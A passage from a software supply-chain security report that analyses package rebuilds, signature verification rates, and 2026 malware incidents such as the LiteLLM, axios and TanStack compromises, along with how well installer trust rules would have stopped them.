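Packages with compiled code were much harder to verify than those written purely in Python, because the output depends on the compiler and its settings. This limits the method for machine learning in particular, since PyTorch, vLLM and many other central libraries contain compiled code.

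The researchers call their rates lower bounds, since a program that knew more about each project would verify more packages. Google's OSS Rebuild takes that approach, using build instructions tailored to each package. In a comparison on 600 popular packages, the researchers' program verified 331 and Google's verified 158. For 39% of the packages, neither program succeeded. Google's did better on the npm packages it was designed to support, verifying 46% against 39%. The researchers ran both programs themselves, and someone with more experience of Google's might have verified more packages with it.

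### What a matching rebuild proves

A rebuild can expose tampering that a signature can't. If an attacker poisons the build cache of fastload, the example library from earlier, the malicious release still has a valid signature and attestation, but it won't match a clean build of the same commit. The same comparison would expose a malicious package uploaded with a stolen token. It doesn't depend on anyone's key, so it would still work if the elliptic curves behind today's signatures were broken.

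As with quantized models, a match doesn't show whether the source is safe. It also doesn't show who published the package.

Matches at level 3 leave another gap because the comparison ignores differences in certain files, including `_version.py`, which many Python packages generate automatically. Python can run that file like any other, so an attacker who knew which files were ignored might hide code there. Solarin and colleagues therefore treat a level 3 match as evidence that the package and source correspond, but do not claim that every ignored difference is harmless.

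A mismatch is much less informative than a match. Suppose someone finishes rebuilding 10,000 npm packages without provenance, and an attacker had added malware to one of them during the original build. At the rates above, about 4,700 untampered packages would also fail to match, and a reviewer would have to search for the malicious one among them. Debian has far fewer false alarms because its own machines build the packages and record which tools they used. Solarin and colleagues suggest that services such as GitHub Actions could record the same information and store it in each package. Registries could first publish rebuild results as warnings, and later set stricter standards for the most important packages.

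### Which installers check

Almost nobody checked signatures on PyPI in the PGP years. *PyPI and GPG Signatures* (Warsaw, 2016) quotes a May 2016 message from Donald Stufft, one of PyPI's administrators, who wrote that he knew of only one tool that actively supported checking them. That tool was Debian's uscan, which looks for new versions of the software that Debian packages. Stufft added that when a check failed, it was not unusual for Debian's packagers to turn off checking for that project or accept the new key without investigating.

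Still, a check by one packager can protect everyone who installs the packaged version. In the discussion *GPG Signature support removed from PyPI*, one contributor said that OpenStack, a large cloud-computing project, published its signatures elsewhere and that Linux packagers knew where to find them. Another contributor, a packager himself, said he usually preferred to check a signed tag on the source code.

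Maven Central's figures also suggest that few people verify signatures. Maven, the standard Java build tool, checks each download against a checksum but doesn't check the required signatures unless the user adds a plugin. If most Java developers checked signatures, more than a quarter of their checks would fail, and they would surely have complained until publishers fixed their keys. Docker's tool also checked signatures only if the user turned the check on. When Docker announced in July 2025 that it was retiring its signing system, it said fewer than 0.05% of downloads from Docker Hub used it.

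PyPI checks attestations at upload and rejects signatures that could never be verified, but the usual Python installers don't repeat the check. Trail of Bits wrote in November 2024 that verification by installers was "notably missing", and that it was working on a way to add it to pip through plugins. This appears to have changed little by mid-2026. In the talk *PSF Security Engineer Update (PyCon US 2026)*, Larson (2026), the Python Software Foundation's security engineer, advised users to audit their dependencies and pin the versions they install. The talk mentioned new lock files and cooldowns but no attestation check in pip. Both pip and uv can compare a download with a hash that the user has recorded.

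npm works in a similar way. During installation it compares each package with a hash from the registry or the lock file. To check signatures and provenance, the user has to run a separate command, `npm audit signatures`.

pnpm, an alternative installer for npm packages, goes further if the user asks it to. Since November 2025 it has offered a setting that refuses a release with weaker evidence of its origin than an earlier release of the same package. In September 2026 Santos-Grueiro found 4,516 public GitHub repositories that had turned it on. He could not search private ones, so the true number is higher, but it is probably a tiny share of all JavaScript projects. The setting considers what kind of evidence a release has, not which repository it names. In 37.1% of these repositories, the owners had exempted at least one package or version from the rule. Some exemptions are sensible, because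 honest maintainers sometimes publish a release by hand, but they show how quickly people make exceptions when a check gets in their way, as Stufft had seen at Debian.

For models, too, checking a signature usually remains a separate step that the user has to remember, even with NVIDIA's and IBM's signed releases.

Many users haven't taken the simpler step of pinning versions, which means asking for an exact version of a package. In 2026, attackers published malicious versions of LiteLLM, a library that lets a program call many different language models in the same way. According to Larson, about 40% to 50% of LiteLLM installations were unpinned at the time.

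Lock files may be the easiest place to add a check of the publisher. Brett Cannon, who wrote the standard for Python's new lock file, explains in *Why pylock.toml includes digital attestations* that the file can record attestation data along with versions and hashes. If a project normally publishes through a trusted workflow and someone uploads a malicious release directly, a user could notice the missing attestation by comparing the new lock file with the old one. Trail of Bits suggested in 2024 that installers make this comparison automatically.

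### What practitioners say

Interviews help explain these counts. For *An Industry Interview Study of Software Signing for Supply Chain Security* (2024), Kalu, Singla and colleagues interviewed 18 experienced security practitioners at 13 organisations. They asked how each organisation signed software, what obstacles it faced, how important signing was, and whether past attacks or industry standards had influenced it. They also mapped where companies sign or could sign during software production. The practitioners disagreed about how much signing matters for supply chain security.

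That disagreement fits the low rates of verification. A strict signature check will sometimes block a legitimate release, and a team whose own security experts doubt that signatures matter much has little reason to accept that.

*Why Johnny Adopts Identity-Based Software Signing* (Kalu and Torres-Arias, 2025) reports on interviews with 17 industry experts about Sigstore. The interviews covered the advantages and problems of the experts' signing tools, how and why their choice of tools had changed, and when the tools were hard to use. The study starts from the view that older tools such as PGP burden people with managing keys and identifying signers. The registry counts strongly support this, since nearly all the bad signatures on Maven Central and PyPI failed because of key problems.

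A third study, *Analyzing Challenges in Deployment of the SLSA Framework* (2024), examined 1,523 discussions of SLSA, the framework for grading builds, from the issue trackers of 233 GitHub repositories. The researchers used a program to group the discussions by shared words, then read them to identify themes. They found four main challenges and five suggested strategies for dealing with them. The two biggest challenges were that SLSA was complicated to implement and that its requirements were not clearly explained.

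This helps explain why PyPI's attestations spread so much faster than PGP signatures had. Maintainers who already used trusted publishing did not have to understand SLSA or Sigstore, because the publishing tool produced the attestations for them. It also suggests that the share of uploads with attestations, 17%, is a poor measure of how many maintainers care about signing, or even know that their releases are signed.

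None of the three studies can show how common a problem is. Two interviewed small groups of experts, who probably know more about signing than most developers. The third used GitHub discussions from projects where someone had at least considered SLSA, so it leaves out teams that had never heard of it. The papers are also not fully independent of one another, because Kalu co-wrote the 2024 count of signatures, the 2026 rebuild study and both interview studies.

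Automatic signing removes much of the work for publishers, but users still have to find the attestation before they can check it. Even experienced Python users found this difficult at first. When woodruffw announced PyPI's support for attestations on a Python forum in November 2024 (*PyPI now supports digital attestations*), one person asked where the attestations were. Another had found that users had to open a package's list of files and click "view details" beside one of them. That page linked to the latest version of the publishing workflow but did not show which commit the release came from. To find the commit, users had to follow a link to the public log and look through the technical fields of the signing certificate.

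## Case reports: stolen credentials and validly signed malware

During 2026, attackers put malware into several packages that machine-learning teams install every day. The projects, registries and affected companies published reports, usually with enough detail to work out what a check of the package would have found. These reports cannot show how many attacks such checks prevented. If an upload credential stolen from a project with trusted publishing expires before the thief uses it, there is no malicious release and probably no report.

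Some attackers stole a long-lived token and uploaded their malware from outside the project's usual workflow. Their releases had no attestation, so a user who required one could have rejected them. Other attackers took over the workflow itself, so their malware came with a valid attestation and would have passed the same check.

### LiteLLM and telnyx

Computers that run LiteLLM often hold access keys for several model providers, because LiteLLM connects programs to many language models. At 10:39 UTC on 24 March 2026, an attacker used the project's upload token to publish a malicious version on PyPI, and soon added another. Both versions sent the attacker credentials and files from the machines that installed them.

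In *Security Townhall Updates*, Dholakia and Jaff (2026), who run the company behind LiteLLM, trace the theft to Trivy, a tool that scans software for known security flaws. LiteLLM's build system had not pinned Trivy to a particular version, and it installed one that contained malware. Every step of the build ran in the same environment, which also held long-lived tokens for publishing to PyPI and to container registries, so Trivy could read all of these tokens even though it needed none of them. According to PyPI's *Incident Report*, the attack on Trivy also led to malicious releases of telnyx, a communications company's Python library.

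A user who compared the new LiteLLM file's hash with the one on PyPI would have found a match, because PyPI lists the hash of whatever the account uploads. Checking for an attestation would not have helped either. LiteLLM adopted trusted publishing only after the attack, so its good releases had no attestations and a missing one would not have seemed unusual. The project used CircleCI for its builds, which is not one of the four services PyPI lists as supporting trusted publishing. A lock file, or at least an exact version number, protected users best because it kept their installers fetching an older release.

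PyPI and the project disagree about how long the malware was available. Dholakia and Jaff say about 40 minutes. PyPI counts 2 hours and 32 minutes from the upload until it quarantined the project, which stops installers from downloading it, and more than 119,000 downloads in that time. PyPI's figure fits the number of downloads much better. People normally install LiteLLM 15 to 20 million times a week, or about 1,700 times a minute:

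1,700 × 40 minutes = 68,000 installations

1,700 × 152 minutes ≈ 258,000 installations

The malicious versions almost certainly were not downloaded 119,000 times in a period when all versions together usually have 68,000 downloads. Over the longer period, they made up about 46% of the expected total, which matches PyPI's estimate that 40% to 50% of installations were unpinned. The number of victims is probably well below 119,000, since one automated build can download the same package many times a day.

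Nobody reported the malware for the first 79 minutes. PyPI took another 72 minutes to act, and received most of the 13 user reports in that time. The telnyx case took 3 hours and 42 minutes in total, even though PyPI had a system that automatically quarantines a project once enough trusted researchers have reported it.

LiteLLM plans to sign its releases with Cosign so that users can recognise a fake even if a thief has the PyPI token. This will work only if the thief can't also use the signing identity. In LiteLLM's March build system, a compromised scanner might have been able to sign the malware too. The project's plan to run tests, scans and publishing in separate environments is therefore at least as important as the signatures.

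### Axios and OpenAI's signing certificate

On 31 March, a week after the attack on LiteLLM, two malicious versions of axios appeared on npm. Axios is a JavaScript library for sending web requests, with roughly 100 million downloads a week. UNU's *When Trust Becomes a Weapon* says the malware was available for just under three hours. Both versions installed an extra package that stole credentials and gave the attacker remote control of the machine.

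In *Re*, a message to a security mailing list, Solar Designer (2026) quotes the lead maintainer as saying that the attacker took over the maintainer's computer through a deception involving impersonation, a fake Slack workspace and a Microsoft Teams meeting. The maintainer had two-factor authentication on "practically everything", according to VentureBeat, but this gives little protection once an intruder controls a computer that is already logged in.

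In this case a missing attestation would have been a useful warning. VentureBeat cites a comparison by the security company Endor Labs, which found that the genuine version 1.14.0 had provenance, a record of its trusted publisher and a link to a specific commit, while the malicious version 1.14.1 had none of these. *Supply Chain Attack on Axios Pulls Malicious Dependency from npm* (2026) reports that the new versions also had no matching release on GitHub. It adds that axios still had an open request to adopt trusted publishing, so the project may have used it for only some of its releases. A user who compared 1.14.1 with 1.14.0 could have refused it, and pnpm's optional rule against weaker evidence makes that comparison automatically. npm installed the new version without comparing the two.

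One of the automated jobs that installed axios 1.14.1 was part of OpenAI's process for signing its Mac apps, including ChatGPT and Codex. The job had access to the signing certificate and its key. OpenAI's *Our response to the Axios developer tool compromise* (2026) concludes that these were probably not stolen, because of when the malware ran and when the job loaded the certificate. OpenAI decided to revoke the certificate anyway.

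The decision makes sense because an attacker with the key could sign a fake ChatGPT app that appeared to come from OpenAI, whereas if OpenAI replaced the certificate, users would only have to update their apps. However, revoking the old certificate immediately would also have disrupted people with genuine apps, since macOS would block new downloads and launches of anything signed with it. When software has trusted timestamps, a carefully chosen revocation date can spare earlier releases, as in the previous example, but OpenAI expected the block to cover every app signed with the old certificate, including those signed before 31 March.

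A second check allowed OpenAI to wait. Apple requires developers who distribute Mac apps outside its store to submit them for an automatic malware scan, called notarization, and macOS by default blocks downloaded apps that have not passed it. OpenAI arranged for Apple to refuse to notarize any new app signed with the old certificate. A thief could still have signed a fake app, but users would have had to override a warning to open it. OpenAI also reviewed every past notarization under the certificate and found nothing unexpected, though this review could not detect a fake app that the thief had signed but never sent to Apple.

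OpenAI announced the problem on 10 April and set the revocation for 8 May, promising to move the date forward if it saw misuse. Older versions would then stop receiving updates and might stop working. The company told users to update inside the app or from its official pages, and to ignore installers that arrived by email or through advertisements. Users needed that warning because a public request to reinstall ChatGPT gives criminals a convincing pretext for sending out fake copies.

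OpenAI blames a misconfigured workflow. The workflow referred to one of its components by a label that the publisher could move to a different version, rather than by a fixed commit hash. It also had no minimum age for new packages, so it installed an axios release that was at most three hours old.

### Ultralytics, December 2024

Ultralytics publishes widely used object-detection models and the Python library that runs them. In December 2024, attackers released four malicious versions of the library on PyPI. According to PyPI's *Supply-chain attack analysis* (2024), they inserted malware into the first two by tampering with the cache of the project's build workflow. They uploaded the other two with a stolen PyPI token, an old one that the project had apparently kept after it adopted trusted publishing.

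The table shows what different checks would have found, including a clean rebuild from the public source code.

| Check | 8.3.41 and 8.3.42, through the workflow | 8.3.45 and 8.3.46, with the old token |
|---|---|---|
| File's hash matches PyPI's | Yes | Yes |
| Has a valid attestation | Yes | No |
| Attestation names the project's own workflow | Yes | No attestation |
| Source repository shows a matching release | Yes | No |
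| Rebuild matches the published file | No | No source to rebuild |

A user who required an attestation would therefore have accepted the first two versions and refused the others. In practice, almost nobody could do this, because PyPI had introduced attestations only weeks earlier and the usual installers did not check them. Snyk's *Ultralytics AI Pwn Request Supply Chain Attack* (2024) reports that version 8.3.41 stayed on PyPI for about 12 hours, 8.3.42 for one hour and 8.3.45 for about eight.

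The attestations were more useful to the investigators. Attestations on the first two versions and Sigstore's public logs showed that the files had come through the project's workflow. The malware had therefore entered in the source code or during the build, and investigators could set aside a stolen PyPI password as the cause. They later found the poisoned cache. When two more versions appeared without attestations or any activity in the source repository, they could tell that the attacker was now using a token. Google's open-source security team, writing for deps.dev, says that responders could follow the attack as it happened.

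The head of Ultralytics said at first that the attack appeared to have "bypassed PyPI provenance signing". According to Socket, a company that scans packages for malware, William Woodruff, who had helped build the system, rejected this. The attestations on the first two versions were valid and accurately named the workflow that produced them. Woodruff blamed weak security in the project's own build process.

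PyPI concluded that a project that makes all its releases through trusted publishing probably no longer needs a token that has gone unused for a long time, and that PyPI could help remove it. PyPI opened a public task for this in 2024. Fifteen months later, the axios case showed that npm had the same problem, since an attacker could still publish without going through the workflow that had produced version 1.14.0.

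### TanStack's 84 signed releases

TanStack is a family of JavaScript libraries for building web applications. On 11 May 2026 an attacker published 84 malicious versions of 42 TanStack packages in about six minutes. OSV's *GHSA-g7cv-rxg3-hmpx* (2026), the security advisory on the attack, confirms that npm accepted them through the project's genuine trusted-publishing setup. The attacker had not stolen an npm password or token.

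TanStack's Tanner Linsley wrote an account of the attack the same day, which traeai's *Postmortem* reprints. It gives the following sequence, in UTC.

1. In the morning, a stranger proposed a change to TanStack's code. An automated job ran the proposed code to measure how it would affect the size of the software. The code planted a harmful file in a cache that the release workflow also used.
2. At 11:31 the stranger emptied the proposal and closed it. The file stayed in the cache.
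3. At 19:15 a maintainer accepted an unrelated fix from someone else. This started the release workflow, which loaded the poisoned cache.
4. The project's tests failed, so the workflow skipped its publishing step. By then the attacker's code was already running. It took the workflow's identity token from memory and uploaded the malicious packages to npm itself.
5. The maintainer had accepted another fix at 19:16. This started a second run, which published another malicious version of each package.

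The person who wrote the measuring job had foreseen that strangers might submit hostile code and tried to give the job read-only access, but the permission setting did not apply to the cache.

A user who verified one of these packages would have seen the correct repository, the correct workflow and the main branch, so requiring an exact match on all three would not have blocked the malicious versions. A lock file from before the attack would have blocked them, and so would a rule against installing very new releases.

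SLSA found one warning sign in the public record. Both runs of the workflow failed, yet new versions appeared on npm while they were in progress. An alert for that combination could have warned TanStack within minutes, but the usual verification tools do not check whether a run succeeded. The sign also existed only because the attacker carelessly broke the tests, and Linsley notes that malware that didn't break them could have spread unnoticed for hours longer.

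TanStack had no alert for unexpected releases and learned of the attack from an outside researcher at about 19:50, half an hour after the first uploads. It could not withdraw most of the malicious versions because npm doesn't let a project remove a package that other packages depend on. TanStack had to mark them as unsafe and wait for npm's staff to take them down, which left the malware available for longer.

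### How the TanStack malware spread

The malware in TanStack's packages was a worm that stole a developer's credentials, looked up which other packages that developer maintained, and published infected versions of them. *Mini Shai-Hulud May 11 Wave (CVE-2026-45321)* (NewMaxx, 2026) cites counts of at least 169 packages and 373 malicious versions by the next day. The affected packages included Mistral AI's libraries for calling its language models, on both npm and PyPI, and guardrails-ai, a Python library for checking language models' input and output.

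The evidence of valid provenance covers TanStack's 84 versions and may not apply to all the others. The worm also collected npm tokens. A version that it uploaded with a stolen token from a developer's laptop would normally have had no provenance, so a check for missing provenance might have caught it if the package's earlier releases had provenance.

Other organisations lost data without publishing any infected packages. Grafana Labs' *Post-incident review for TanStack npm supply chain ransom incident* (2026) says that the intrusion reached the company's GitHub environment but not its customers' production systems. In September the security company CrowdSec disclosed that an attacker had copied about 170 of its private repositories. According to The Hacker News' *CrowdSec Says TanStack npm Attack Led to Copy of 170 Private GitHub* (2026), the attacker used a GitHub token linked to the TanStack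 attack and the account of a former employee. Removing the infected package would not have prevented this, because a stolen token works until someone revokes it.

The TanStack attack also affected OpenAI, three days after the date the company had set for revoking its old Mac certificate. In *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (13 May 2026), OpenAI said that the worm had infected two employees' computers and, from there, stolen a limited amount of credential material from internal source-code repositories. Those repositories contained signing certificates for OpenAI's Windows, Mac and phone apps.

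OpenAI again found no sign that anyone had misused the certificates, and again replaced them. Mac users had to update by 12 June, five weeks after the previous deadline, but users of the other apps did not need to do anything. OpenAI gave the same reason as before for not revoking the old certificate immediately.

After the axios attack, OpenAI had begun to give its computers stricter installation settings, including a minimum age for new packages and software that validates provenance. The two infected computers did not yet have these settings, which OpenAI says would have prevented the download. The minimum age is probably the setting that would have done so, because the malicious packages had valid provenance.

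### Was it "SLSA Level 3", and was it the first?

Several reports on the TanStack attack said that the malicious packages had valid attestations at SLSA Build Level 3, the framework's strictest grade for build systems. The SLSA project replied that the attestations were valid but that npm's built-in provenance meets only Level 2. A Level 3 platform would have blocked the poisoned cache.

SLSA has an interest in defending its own framework, but its argument is easy to check against its published Level 3 rules, which forbid the kind of cache tampering that happened at TanStack. The press reports were therefore wrong about the level, although they were right that a user who checked the provenance would have accepted malware. A valid signature on an attestation does not show which level the build platform met. To learn that, a user has to find out what the platform named in the attestation guarantees.

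SLSA also concedes that Level 3 would not have been a complete defence, because an attacker can steal other credentials through the setting that let a stranger's code run in TanStack's repository.

The malicious Ultralytics releases 8.3.41 and 8.3.42 had valid attestations 17 months before the TanStack attack, so some coverage was wrong to call TanStack the first case of malware with valid provenance. TanStack may still be the first large attack in which malware had npm's fuller record of source and build, since PyPI's default attestations cover only the upload.

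### Red Hat's compromised account

The attack on Red Hat came three weeks later. Red Hat's *RHSB-2026-006 Supply chain compromise of @redhat-cloud-services npm packages* (2026) reports that someone used a compromised GitHub account to add unauthorised code. Better isolation between builds would not have stopped this, because the attacker could change the source repositories directly. Tech Times' *Red Hat npm Packages Compromised, 57 More Follow* (2026) reports that the account belonged to an employee and that the attack affected 32 packages on 1 June. Two days later the same family of malware infected 57 packages from other maintainers.

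The Red Hat packages had valid provenance from the company's own repositories, although a user who accepted only builds from the main branch would have rejected them. Checking for code review might also have helped, because nobody had reviewed the attacker's changes. The latest version of SLSA adds a Source Track, which records whether a project's review rules were in force when a change was merged. If the project publishes that record, a company could use it to reject releases built from unreviewed code.

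Red Hat told its customers they did not need to do anything. The affected packages are parts of the web interface for its Hybrid Cloud Console, and the company had not released a new version of the console during the attack. Its release process also removes installation scripts, where the malware was. That precaution works whether or not a package has a valid signature. Red Hat's advice did not cover outside developers who had installed the packages from npm. Tech Times told them to treat every credential on the affected machine as stolen.

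### What GitHub and npm changed

GitHub introduced defences for npm and for its own build workflows between March and July 2026. Ose and Steindler (2026) summarised them on 28 July in *Disrupting supply chain attacks on npm and GitHub Actions*. The table compares the main changes, as listed in InfoQ's *GitHub Hardens npm and Actions Defaults, Drawing Debate over Delays versus Signing* (2026), with the attacks described above.

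| Change | Attack it might have hindered | What an attacker could still do |
|---|---|---|
| Important npm accounts can't publish for 72 hours after a change of email address or the use of a recovery code | Axios, where the attacker changed the maintainer's email address | Leave the address alone, or wait three days |
| Workflows no longer fetch strangers' code in the situations that attackers most often exploit, unless a project allows it | TanStack and Ultralytics | Change the repository through a stolen account |
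| Jobs that strangers can start may read the shared cache but not write to it | TanStack and Ultralytics | Change the repository through a stolen account |
| npm version 12 does not run installation scripts by default | TanStack and Red Hat | Write malware that starts when someone uses the package |
| A new version can wait until a maintainer approves it with a second login factor | TanStack and Red Hat | Attack projects that have not turned this on |

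GitHub also made Dependabot, its tool for proposing updates, wait three days before suggesting a new version. npm's trusted publishing now accepts CircleCI, which LiteLLM used, although LiteLLM's stolen token was for PyPI. A firewall that records where a workflow sends data is still in preview.

Most of these changes take effect without any work by maintainers, but InfoQ points out that trusted publishing and the approval step, the strongest protections, are still optional.

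The changes started an argument on Hacker News, a discussion site for programmers, about whether delays can replace author signatures. One commenter, lrvick, described paying eight dollars for the expired email domain of a package's only author. With a password reset, lrvick could then have sent code to about 70,000 companies. A 72-hour freeze would not have helped, because nobody was watching the account. Lrvick and others want npm to support the kind of author signatures that Linux distributions have used since the 1990s. npm has declined such proposals for a decade, arguing that signing would deter contributors.

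Another commenter, acdha, replied that Linux distributions are safer mainly because fewer people can publish and updates take longer to reach users. acdha also argued that a build system controlled by an attacker will sign the malware too.

That describes TanStack and Ultralytics well, where the workflow's identity was the only one users could check. It is a weaker argument against author signatures. If TanStack's maintainers had also signed each release with keys kept outside the workflow, the attacker could not have produced their signatures. The same applies to the attacker who used the token stolen from LiteLLM. Author signatures would have been less reliable for axios, because the attacker controlled the lead maintainer's computer and might have been able to use a key stored there.

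The approval step offers much of the same protection with less effort. An attacker has to take over the workflow and also get past a maintainer's second login factor. npm enforces this requirement for everyone who installs the package, whereas an author's signature protects only those who check it. Judging by the registry counts, few people probably would. However, users have to trust npm to enforce the rule, and a copy from a mirror carries no proof that a maintainer approved it.

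### Valid provenance after July

Malware with valid provenance continued to appear after these changes. On 28 August, Socket's *OpenAPI React Query Codegen Compromised in Mini Shai-Hulud npm Supply Chain Attack* (2026) reported ten malicious versions of a tool that generates code for web applications, all with valid provenance.

On 9 September an attacker used a stolen maintainer account to publish malware in dforge-mcp, an npm package that lets AI agents use outside tools through the Model Context Protocol. *Attackers Abuse npm Trusted Publishing in GHAPPIER Campaign* (Mascellino, 2026) describes an investigation by the security company CloudSEK. The maintainer had not published an advisory by then, so the details come from CloudSEK alone.

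The attacker could change the project's main branch. CloudSEK suspects that the attacker got this access through malware on a developer's computer, but could not confirm it. The attacker changed the release workflow to publish without approval, then used it to build the malicious version. The attestation correctly named the repository and the attacker's commit, so the package would have passed npm's signature check. Requiring builds to come from the main branch would have exposed the Red Hat packages, but not this one.

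The malware also avoided installation scripts. It ran only when someone started the tool server, so installing the package alone did no harm, but npm's new default would not have stopped the malware. The malicious version was the latest one for just under 36 minutes, and CloudSEK found no evidence that the attacker had compromised any organisation through it.

CloudSEK advises projects to raise an alarm whenever someone changes the conditions that start a release workflow. In this case, an alarm would have given the maintainer 14 minutes' warning before the workflow could publish.

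## Replays: which rules would have stopped past attacks

A replay applies the same rules to many attacks, unlike a case report, which covers one. The fullest replay is in *A Difference Without a Distinction*, where Igor Santos-Grueiro also measured how common provenance is.

He collected 12 attacks, from eslint-scope in 2018 to axios in 2026. In each, an attacker used a maintainer's stolen token or account to publish malicious versions of an existing package. Ten of the attacks were on npm and two on PyPI, and together they produced 41 malicious releases. He then worked in four steps.

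1. He reconstructed each malicious release's record from advisories and the projects' own reports, because registries delete such releases. The record includes the publishing account, any attestation and the time of removal.
2. He put the record back into the package's real release history.
3. He applied a rule to the releases in order, as an installer would have done at the time.
4. He counted the malicious releases that the rule refused, and the honest ones it refused in the 90 days before and after each attack.

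The choice of attacks limits the results. Santos-Grueiro left out attacks that hijacked a build workflow, such as the one on TanStack, because the resulting releases carry the usual evidence. None of the 41 releases is a model file or a container image.

### The cost of refusing weaker evidence

The main rule he tested is pnpm's optional one against weaker evidence. It gives each release a rank of 2 for a trusted publisher, 1 for provenance alone and 0 for neither, and applies a simple test:

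refuse a release if its rank < the highest rank among the package's earlier releases

"Earlier" refers to the publication date, not the version number. Once a package has had provenance, every version published afterwards must have it too, so only packages that have never had it are exempt. In July 2024, for example, a version of undici-types came out without provenance, apparently by oversight, since the same account had published the previous version. pnpm's rule blocks that version and the next seven, until provenance returned.

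To measure how often installations fail under the rule, Santos-Grueiro used pnpm 10.29.3 to plan an installation of the latest version of each of npm's 1,000 most-downloaded packages. With the rule on, 16 (1.6%) failed. Of 997 packages drawn at random from those updated most recently, 76 (7.6%) failed. When he repeated the 92 failures without the rule, all but one succeeded.

In 83 of the 92 cases, pnpm had refused one of the package's dependencies rather than the package itself. A single release can therefore break many installations. Version 6.3.1 of semver, a small library for comparing version numbers, caused 29 of the failures, including 14 of the 16 among popular packages. The 1.6% failure rate for popular packages thus depends heavily on that one release, and Santos-Grueiro puts the rate's 95% interval at 0.0% to 4.5%.

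Private registries that drop attestations can cause more failures. *Trust policy downgrades*, from the documentation for aube, another installer with the same rule, warns that dropping them makes a good release look like a downgrade.

### What the rule catches

The rule refused 17 of the 41 malicious releases.

| Attack | Strongest earlier evidence | Malicious releases refused |
|---|---|---|
| Ultralytics, 2024 (token uploads only) | PyPI attestation | 2 of 2 |
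| @rspack/core, 2024 | Provenance | 1 of 1 |
| eslint-config-prettier, 2025 | Provenance | 4 of 4 |
| nx, 2025 | Provenance | 8 of 8 |
| axios, 2026 | Trusted publisher | 2 of 2 |
| Seven others, including LiteLLM and telnyx | None | 0 of 24 |

The clean split in the table comes partly from the method. Santos-Grueiro assumed that the malicious releases carried no evidence, and a release with no evidence always ranks below one with some. For @rspack/core and eslint-config-prettier, he had to infer that the evidence was missing for at least one release.

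The attackers could also have got 15 of the 17 refused releases accepted by adding evidence. For 13 of them, the attacker could have built the malware in their own repository and attached the genuine provenance from that build, since pnpm doesn't check the repository's name. For the other two, the axios releases, the attacker controlled the maintainer's npm account and could have registered a new trusted publisher. The attackers had no reason to add this evidence because hardly anyone was using the rule.

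The rule also blocked 60 legitimate releases around the time of the attacks. Of these, 56 were LiteLLM's, because the project adopted attestations after its attack and then published some releases without them.

npm offers projects another defence, a setting that refuses uploads made with a token. It would have stopped the 20 malicious releases for which the attacker had only a stolen token, including some from packages with no earlier evidence. It would have stopped none of the 21 that came from a hijacked account. Unlike pnpm's rule, this setting protects every user of the package, but only if the maintainers turn it on.

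### A security fix and a takeover with the same record

The semver failure shows why the rule is hard to improve. In June 2023 semver's maintainers released version 7.5.2, with provenance, to fix a flaw that let an attacker stall a program with specially written text. Many projects still used the older 6.x versions, so in July a maintainer copied the fix to that line and published this backport by hand as 6.3.1.

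The attacker who took over axios also published on two release lines. They released the malicious 1.14.1 first, then 0.30.4 about 40 minutes later for projects that still used the old 0.x versions.

| | semver 6.3.1 | axios 0.30.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence on the newer line | Provenance | Trusted publisher |
| Evidence on the previous release of the same line | None | None |
| Evidence on this release | None | None |
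| Who published it | A maintainer | An attacker using the lead maintainer's account |
| Contents | A security fix | Malware |
| pnpm's rule | Refuse | Refuse |
| The same rule, applied to each line separately | Accept | Accept |

pnpm's error message describes the semver fix as a "possible package takeover". One user asked pnpm to compare releases only within the same line, but a pnpm maintainer replied that someone with a stolen token can publish on any line. The replay supports the maintainer. Comparing within lines would avoid up to 59 of the 92 failed installations, but it would accept axios 0.30.4 and two of the malicious eslint-config-prettier releases.

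The public record for axios contained one clue. SafeDep's *axios Compromised* reports that the last genuine 0.x release, 0.30.3, listed the maintainer's real email address, which the attacker later changed. A rule that compared addresses would have flagged both malicious versions. It would also have raised 17 other alerts in Santos-Grueiro's samples, and an attacker can avoid it by not changing the address.

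Users deal with the semver problem by making exceptions. Of the public repositories that turn on pnpm's rule, 994 exempt only semver 6.3.1, which is fairly safe because the exception covers one known file. Another 290 exempt whole packages. Someone who exempted all versions of axios after pnpm refused the legitimate 0.30.3 would have accepted the malicious 0.30.4. aube's built-in list of 12 exempt packages includes semver, but also eslint-config-prettier and ua-parser-js, which attackers have taken over before. Its rule would therefore not stop a repeat of the eslint-config-prettier attack.

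A better solution is to stop checking old releases. pnpm has a setting for this, and with a limit of 30 days no popular package failed. Failures among the recently updated packages fell from 77 to 19. The rule would still have covered 16 of the 17 malicious releases, because registries removed them within days. (Nobody recorded when the other one disappeared.)

Maintainers can also prevent legitimate releases from being refused by publishing all of them through a trusted publisher. In April 2026 the uuid library backported a security fix to three older release lines, two through its trusted publisher and one by hand. pnpm refused only the one published by hand, and five days later the project released that fix again through the trusted publisher.

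### A census of npm malware

Twelve attacks are a small sample, so Santos-Grueiro also went through every npm malware advisory on GitHub from April 2023 to September 2026. He found 1,654 established packages that had been attacked. Only 289 of them, or 17.5%, had provenance or a trusted publisher on an earlier release, so the rule had nothing to compare for the rest.

The 95% interval is wide, from 6.5% to 43.9%, because the packages belong to only 33 separate incidents. A worm that spreads through one company's packages can add hundreds, all published the same way. Two such waves supplied about half of the packages with earlier evidence. Without them, the share would be 9.3%.

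pnpm's rule would have refused at most 507 of the 4,229 malicious versions, or 12%. It would have accepted another 119, presumably including TanStack's 84, because they came through the project's own trusted publisher. The share refused should rise as more projects adopt trusted publishing, but so will the reward for attacking workflows.

### Rules that fix the signer's identity

Another kind of rule, like the recorded identity suggested earlier for PyPI packages, raises an alert whenever the signer's full identity changes. Santos-Grueiro tested this rule on 165 npm and PyPI packages that had at least two releases with keyless signatures. It raised an alert on 125 of them (75.8%).

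Most of these alerts come from a trivial change in the branch or tag named in the Sigstore certificate. If fastload, the example library, publishes from tags, its identity ends in "v2.1.0" for one release and "v2.1.1" for the next, so every release looks like a new signer. The rule raises fewer alerts when it compares less of the identity.

| What must stay the same | Packages with an alert |
|---|---|
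| Repository, workflow file, and branch or tag | 75.8% |
| Repository, workflow file and branch, but any tag | 30.3% |
| Repository and workflow file | 13.9% |
| Repository | 7.9% |

Looser versions of the rule miss more attacks. The Red Hat attacker published from a throwaway branch, which only the first two versions would detect. Santos-Grueiro recommends the second version for projects that publish from branches. An attacker who can write to the repository may still get around it, though, by creating a tag.

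On its own, this kind of rule would have caught none of the 41 malicious releases, because none had a keyless signature and the rule skips a release that has no identity to compare. It needs to be combined with a rule against missing evidence. Santos-Grueiro tested such a combination, which accepts a release only if it carries evidence from a repository that the package has used before. The combination refused the same 17 malicious releases as pnpm's rule, and an attacker could not have bypassed it with provenance from another repository.

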